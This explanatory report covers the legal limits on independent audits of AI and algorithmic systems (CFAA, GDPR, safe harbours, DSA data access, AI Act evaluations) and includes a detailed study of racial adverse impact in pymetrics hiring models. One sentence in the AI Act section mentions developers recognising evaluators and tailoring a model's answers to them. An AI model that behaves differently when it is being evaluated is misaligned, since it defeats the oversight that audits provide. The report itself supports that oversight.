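The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access to obtain information. Almost every website has terms of use, and researchers feared that breaking them could be a crime under the CFAA. In June 2016 four researchers and a journalism organisation challenged the law. One of the researchers was Christian Sandvig, who had helped propose the five audit designs.

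By 2020 only the free-speech claim of two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, remained. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring websites to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as possible targets. They would label every profile as fake and pay any fees, but the fake accounts would still violate the sites' terms. A Justice Department official testified that he didn't expect a prosecution over such research but would not rule one out.

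In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that the plan was not a crime under the CFAA. The court said a person enters without authorisation only by getting around an "authentication gate", such as a password check. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and give people too little warning of a criminal penalty, and that treating violations as crimes would let every website write its own criminal law. Because the plan was legal, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research.

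An auditor who registers for an API, pays and uses the key the vendor issued has the vendor's permission to use it. By the court's reasoning, breaking the vendor's terms would then not be a crime, though the court ruled on consumer websites, not commercial APIs. The auditor's legal position is much weaker after the vendor suspends the account. The opinion quotes another court's view that someone can violate the CFAA once the owner has explicitly withdrawn permission, so opening a second account under another name is a real legal risk.

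Even after the decision, auditors who break the terms can still face a civil lawsuit. The court did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter makes later visits unauthorised, or whether an auditor may borrow a real company's details to pass a check, as Wilson had once done. The ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out. In 2021, the Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether written terms alone can limit a person's access.

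In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The department's definition of that research covers looking for security flaws. A higher error rate for Black speakers is serious but isn't obviously a security flaw, so auditors can't be sure the policy protects them.

### Recording race and ethnicity

Privacy law creates a different problem, because an auditor who compares groups has to record who belongs to which. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of certain sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats the exception as separate from the legal basis that any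 use of personal data requires, so an auditor who records ethnicity needs both.

Explicit consent is the simplest exception for a test with paid volunteers. Auditors can rarely get it for portraits collected from websites, so they may have to rely on national rules for research instead. The ban also covers biometric data used to identify people, so a face-matching test can fall under it even if nobody records race. It doesn't cover gender or age. A paired-name audit is the easiest to do legally because its applicants are fictional.

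The same law gives companies a reason not to record their customers' ethnicity, so an auditor who receives a million real decisions may have no lawful or reliable way to group them by ethnicity.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for a legal one and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue over good-faith research, would treat it as authorised under the CFAA and would waive any terms that prohibit it. Under the technical one, the company would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. It would also offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeal if it did suspend an account.

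In return, researchers would avoid harming users or reading other people's data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That is longer than the roughly seven weeks' notice the vendors in Gender Shades received. The company could not decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Companies can't promise immunity from criminal prosecution, so governments would have to provide it.

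One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, so it would not cover harmful use. This argument works better for the legal promise than for the technical one, because a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account while the attack may still be going on. They therefore suggest that universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance, give them accounts and take responsibility for any misuse.

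Adoption has been partial:

- OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. How much the new wording covers is unclear, and a test of ordinary error rates may not count as safety research.
- Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for traditional security research in 2024, but each reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.
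- HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, introduced a standard statement for AI research in January 2026 that other companies can adopt.

In February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is the most useful of these for subgroup audits, because it covers tests for an "unintended outcome" as well as a security flaw. A company that adopts it exempts the research from conflicting terms and promises not to sue. The statement doesn't separately promise to keep researchers' accounts open or reinstate them. It also requires researchers to use their findings primarily to promote security or safety, and a company might argue that unequal accuracy is neither a security issue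 nor a safety issue.

The statement applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. A bank could adopt it for its own login app, but could not authorise anyone to test the vendor's face-matching model that the app uses. The auditor would need permission from both the bank and the vendor.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

A safe harbour protects people who already have access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large". These have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 does not cover Amazon's face matching, IBM's speech recognition or most hiring software, which are sold to businesses.

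The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's research service, explains the procedure in its *FAQs* (2025). Researchers independent of commercial interests can ask for data already public on the service, and non-profit groups can qualify too. For internal data, researchers must also belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern a systemic risk in the EU. Such risks include harm to the right to non-discrimination, so a study of unequal treatment could qualify.

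A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the company is established decides. It has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain its refusal, and it can extend that period. The company can then ask for changes to the request. Commercial secrecy isn't an automatic reason to refuse, but it may lead to stricter conditions, such as keeping the data in a secure environment.

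Companies have other ways to resist requests for data. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* says it is unclear whether researchers can get internal policy documents or what a platform has inferred about its users. If a company objects to a request, neither the regulator nor the researcher can easily check whether the objection is true.

The process opened in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, but no researcher had yet obtained data. That isn't surprising for a new procedure with a 16-week first stage, but the process is too slow for an auditor who wants to test a model before its next update.

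The EU's Digital Services Act has no category for large AI platforms, as Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the act on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission classified it as a very large search engine. The obligations that come with this designation begin to apply in January 2027.

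In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its audience, and that an ordinary conversation doesn't necessarily involve a web search. They argue that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is untested. A researcher studying whether ChatGPT gives worse search results to people who write in a dialect therefore has a stronger claim to data than one studying its advice on job applications.

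LinkedIn is also a designated platform, so researchers in Europe could ask for records of how it ranks real candidates. The fictitious profiles in the Sandvig case could only have approximated those rankings.

### The Commission's own evaluations

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use much stronger powers under a different law, the AI Act. *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, such as large language models, to investigate systemic risks of the most powerful ones, or to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations when the information the office has already requested isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluations.

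*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the European Commission can demand, including source code, weights and the infrastructure that runs the model. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have, and it covers nearly everything on Casper and colleagues' list. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logging of its tests, which would make it harder for the developer to recognise the evaluators and tailor the model's answers to them.

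To protect the experts' independence, the regulation also requires the Commission to consider their ownership, staff and funding links with developers, including any contracts in the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, so an expert who finds a gap in error rates between subgroups may not be free to publish it.

An outside auditor can't order such an evaluation. The Commission could use these powers to investigate an unequal error rate only if the error rate was relevant to one of the two permitted reasons. The powers don't cover face-matching or speech services that aren't general-purpose models. For most of the services that researchers have audited, queries from an ordinary account remain the only access that doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation.

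### Arrangements between queries and full access

Vendors object to wider access mainly because auditors might leak a model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that competitors regularly try to hire vendors' employees, who may therefore be a greater risk than auditors.

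Several arrangements would reveal more than queries without handing over the model. Each gives someone else some control over the audit:

| Arrangement | What the auditor can learn | Loss of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Research API | Results of calculations on the real weights, which stay on the vendor's servers | The vendor sees the requests and may refuse some |
| Mock model and data | Results of the auditor's own tests on the real system | The vendor runs the tests |
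| Secure room at the vendor | Anything in the weights, code and documents that the vendor makes available there | The vendor controls entry and confidentiality terms |
| Data-use agreement | How the system treated real people | The contract may limit the questions or publication |
| Secure environment under the DSA | Internal records of a very large platform | A regulator sets the conditions, and the platform may run the environment |

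The best form of access depends on the question. To find out whether a bank's login system locks out more darker-skinned women, an auditor would learn more from data shared under an agreement with the bank than from a week in a room with the vendor's model weights. Access to the weights is more useful for finding out whether the model relies on hairstyle. A research API could answer that too, but its designers have to be careful about which internal values it returns, because some combinations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

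Auditors can use the contract to limit their loss of independence. They should agree with the vendor on the questions and the right to publish before anyone sees a result. The vendor could get a fixed period to check the report for trade secrets, but no power to block an unfavourable finding. The report should disclose who paid and which requests the vendor refused. Wilson and Mislove, the researchers in the Sandvig case, later audited the hiring company pymetrics under an agreement with it.

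An auditor with special access can also send part of the same test set from an ordinary customer account to check that the answers match.

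## A hiring vendor's passed audit and its four million decisions

The paired-name audits of language models used invented applicants, but researchers have studied real ones at pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The company's own researchers reported no racial gap large enough to raise legal concern. An outside team that included Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, from the Sandvig case, examined the software in 2020 and passed it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications and found that about a quarter of those from Black applicants had gone to positions where pymetrics recommended Black applicants much less often than the most-recommended group.

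These results don't contradict each other, because the three teams measured different things.

### Games, a score and a threshold

An employer that uses pymetrics sends its applicants to a website to play 12 or 16 short games. One involves popping balloons and measures willingness to take risks. Others measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning ability. The software turns each person's play into a list of numbers. It doesn't use names, résumés or race.

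For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the games of at least 50 people who already do the job. The model learns to distinguish their play from that of random people in pymetrics's database, so an applicant's score reflects how closely their play resembles that of the client's current employees.

The score runs from 0 to 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as "recommend" and anything below as "do not recommend", as pymetrics does in its own published results. Some clients instead split the scores into three or five tiers. With the 0.5 cutoff, the models recommended 58% of applications. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so an employer is unlikely to look at many that were not recommended.

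### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 American regulators adopted a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact, also called disparate impact. An impact ratio below 0.8, meaning that a group is selected at less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate, is a warning sign. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, also looks at whether the difference could be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore flagged a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

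In this invented example, a vendor screens applicants for two positions:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 630 of 900 (70%) | 325 of 500 (65%) | 0.93 |
| Position B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 575 of 1,000 (57.5%) | 0.87 |

Position B fails the first test with a ratio of 0.6. The second test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce. At position B, the vendor recommended 280 of 600 applicants overall, or 46.7%, so:

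z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.467 × 0.533 × (1/100 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.7

A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant, so position B has adverse impact under both tests. If only 10 Black and 50 white people had applied, with the same selection rates, z would be 1.2 and the position would pass.

The problem doesn't show in the pooled figures. Black applicants appear to have an advantage there because 90% of them applied for position A, where most people got through. Bommasani and colleagues argue for testing a vendor's results separately for each position, since the federal guidelines were written to examine one employer's jobs.

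### What pymetrics reported

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) tells customers that it removes bias from each of its algorithms to comply with EEOC rules. Its researchers also checked how 60 models for 26 North American employers had treated about 400,000 real candidates. The average impact ratio for Black candidates compared with white ones was 0.93, well above 0.8.

The company published average ratios for all the jobs and for families of similar jobs, but not the ratio for each job. It reported a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, 0.8 would be 1.3 standard deviations below the average of 0.93. About one model in ten would then fall below 0.8, or about five of the 52 models for which the company could make this comparison. Some of those five results might not be statistically significant, but the average doesn't show whether the ratio for any particular job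 is above 0.8.

### The audit of seven models

The outside team, at Northeastern University in Boston, examined the source code, internal manuals and records of seven completed models, according to *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). The team had the underlying data for only one of them.

The auditors mainly wanted to know whether the code did what pymetrics said it did. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and gender, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The lowest demographic group's pass rate had to be at least four-fifths of the highest's. If no model met this standard and was accurate enough, pymetrics released none.

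The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly and did not use race or gender to make predictions. They also simulated a dishonest client by supplying manipulated data about current employees. Each time, the software either produced a model that passed or stopped.

Two other checks found minor weaknesses. Some groups had more missing game results than others, and pymetrics filled these gaps with the median value for all players. The auditors tried other ways of filling them, and the model they tested still passed. The software also allowed an employee to upload a model that had failed the bias test, but the employee had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist had to review it. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard.

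The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to several limits. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine the company's checks on models already in use. They also did not test whether the games predict performance at work, a limit Wilson emphasised in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

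Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the published paper's eight authors worked there. The auditors took unusual care to limit the company's influence. Pymetrics paid the university before seeing the findings, and the team kept the right to publish bad results. Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits* includes the contract, the budget and an agreement not to work for a competitor. The academics alone wrote the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, but they removed one section at the company's request because it contained trade secrets.

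There is no sign that the payment changed the result. The audit's narrow scope is a bigger problem for anyone who takes "passed" to apply to the whole product. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, and concludes that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

### Position by position

Bommasani and colleagues received pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block publication.

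Pooling all the applications gives the same reassuring result as before. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90.

The researchers then tested each position separately, provided that at least 30 applicants had reported their race:

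| Group | Positions tested | Positions flagged | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Because they ran hundreds of tests, the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni and is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the flagged results. At that rate, about four of the 82 flagged positions would be false alarms. Without the correction, the researchers would have flagged 136.

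Comparing every group with the most-selected group at a position slightly exaggerates the gaps, because that group may have come first partly by luck. But white applicants have only four flags, and they would have many if this exaggeration were the main cause of the flags.

The flagged positions averaged almost 490 applications from Black people, compared with fewer than 170 at the other positions tested. This is partly because a gap is easier to detect with more applicants, so some smaller positions may have similar gaps that the test missed. The difference in size also explains how about a tenth of the positions could receive a quarter of the applications.

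The publicity misdescribed some of these numbers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, applies the 10.6% to all jobs in the dataset, but that figure covers only the 772 jobs that the researchers could test for Black applicants. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is the share of applications. 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one flagged position.

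If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group at each flagged position, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. That is 7.4% of all applications from Black people, or 29% of those to the flagged positions. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320 applications, or 3.7%.

Among Black women, 43.8% of applications went to positions flagged for their group, compared with 35.4% among Black men. These percentages are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants partly because the benchmark becomes the most-selected combination of race and gender, which is usually a harder standard to meet. Overall, the models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men (53.0% against 52.0%), so the 43.8% doesn't show that Black women generally did worse.

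Stanford HAI explains why pooling hides these gaps with a hypothetical tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. In the actual results, very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so there was little to cancel the gaps at the 82 positions. The pooled figure probably looks reassuring mostly because those gaps were diluted by the many positions where the gap was small.

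### How a model could pass and still be flagged

The Northeastern auditors tested models on a reference group, and real applicants may differ from that group. Suppose a model recommends 50% of the white people and 45% of the Black people in the reference group, a ratio of 0.90. If Black applicants play the games a little differently than those in the reference group, the model might recommend only 38% of them. If it still recommends 50% of white applicants, the ratio would be 0.76.

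Wilson and colleagues saw this risk. They could not check whether the reference group resembled the applicants. Pymetrics told them it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, which they called a reasonable safeguard but had not audited. The 82 flagged positions suggest that the retests missed some gaps or caught them late. The published results don't show when each gap appeared or whether pymetrics later replaced the model.

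Nobody has established why the models favoured some groups. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race (Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). She mentions a friend's observation that risk looks different to someone living at the poverty line, which could affect how that person plays the balloon game. The models also learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but Bana says the study has no causal evidence.

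### How far the findings reach

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. This is less of a problem if most of them were never asked. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect such data. The company told the Northeastern auditors that more than 75% of players completed its survey. If that was typical, about half of all applicants never saw the question. The study therefore provides little evidence about employers that didn't ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low. That is likely true of the number of people affected, but the percentage of flagged positions could be higher or lower at the other employers.

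The researchers also applied an American rule to a global dataset. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, 54% gave no country, and the most common city was London. A position flagged for failing the study's measure may therefore not be subject to American law.

Even in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a test by showing that it measures what the job requires, and the applicant can then argue that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. The researchers couldn't settle either point because they had no data on job performance. They also did not see whom employers interviewed or hired. An employer could have ignored the recommendations and hired fairly, although most probably received too many applications to ignore them.

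The data end in 2022, the year the company was sold, so the models now on sale may be better or worse. Lichtenberg reports that the company's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Because one vendor screened for many employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also ask whether the same people kept failing. Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of them. If each decision were independent and every position rejected the average 41.8% of applications, the share would be:

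0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

In their own calculation, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers also found more of these complete rejections than independent decisions would produce. This is unsurprising because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. A second application may therefore get exactly the same score as the first.

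The effect is real, but its cause is less certain. Some people may suit few of the jobs they apply for, and employers deciding separately would also reject them repeatedly. The researchers compared their results with those of Kline and colleagues, who had sent fictional applications to 108 companies, and found no excess of applicants rejected everywhere in that study. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Repeated rejections are much less likely when no applicant is weaker, so this comparison can't show that relying on one vendor caused the difference.

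For a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 people through 495 models. Even the least successful person passed 52. When the simulated applicants chose among plausible jobs, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

### New York's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the first law to regulate hiring algorithms directly, since July 2023. An employer may use a covered automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6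 and keep using the tool, though the employer might face a claim under other laws.

In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics welcomed the law and cited the Northeastern audit as an example of what her company was already doing.

The city's guidance allows the kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a vendor can give an auditor data from several employers, and the official worked example seems to merge it before calculating the ratios. An auditor who did this with the invented positions A and B would publish a lowest ratio of 0.87. An employer hiring only for position B might then post a reassuring audit even though the tool recommends its Black applicants 60% as often as its white ones. Requiring a ratio for each position with enough applicants would fix this, and the auditor could still publish the pooled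 figure.

Compliance is hard to check because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues, cited by Bommasani's team, looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. An outsider can't tell whether the others broke the law or had no covered tool.

The city relies mainly on complaints and has found few violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

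### Workday and the future of the four-fifths rule

DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, tells its members that they remain responsible for decisions they make with a vendor's algorithm. A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to thousands of companies, tests whether the vendor can be responsible too. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker over 40, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that he said used Workday's screening tools. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

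In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If a court holds a vendor liable, whether results are pooled across jobs will matter a great deal, because the vendor will want to present its overall average while the applicants will want to examine particular jobs.

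The federal government is moving away from the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's legal office declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). The office objected that the guidelines could make an employer liable for unequal results regardless of its likely intent. Under the department's reading, a gap like those at the 82 positions would count against an employer only if it pointed to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

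The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the plan to the White House for review. The commission has also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers state the race and sex of their staff, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Without those reports, regulators would have less information for deciding which employers to investigate.

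Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the law behind them. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Civil Rights Act itself protects qualified workers from practices with an unjustified disparate impact. She argues that the act's basic question, whether a test measures what the job requires, applies to algorithms as well. Applicants could still raise that question in court, and auditors could still calculate impact ratios, but the EEOC would no longer endorse 0.8 as the point at which a gap deserves investigation.
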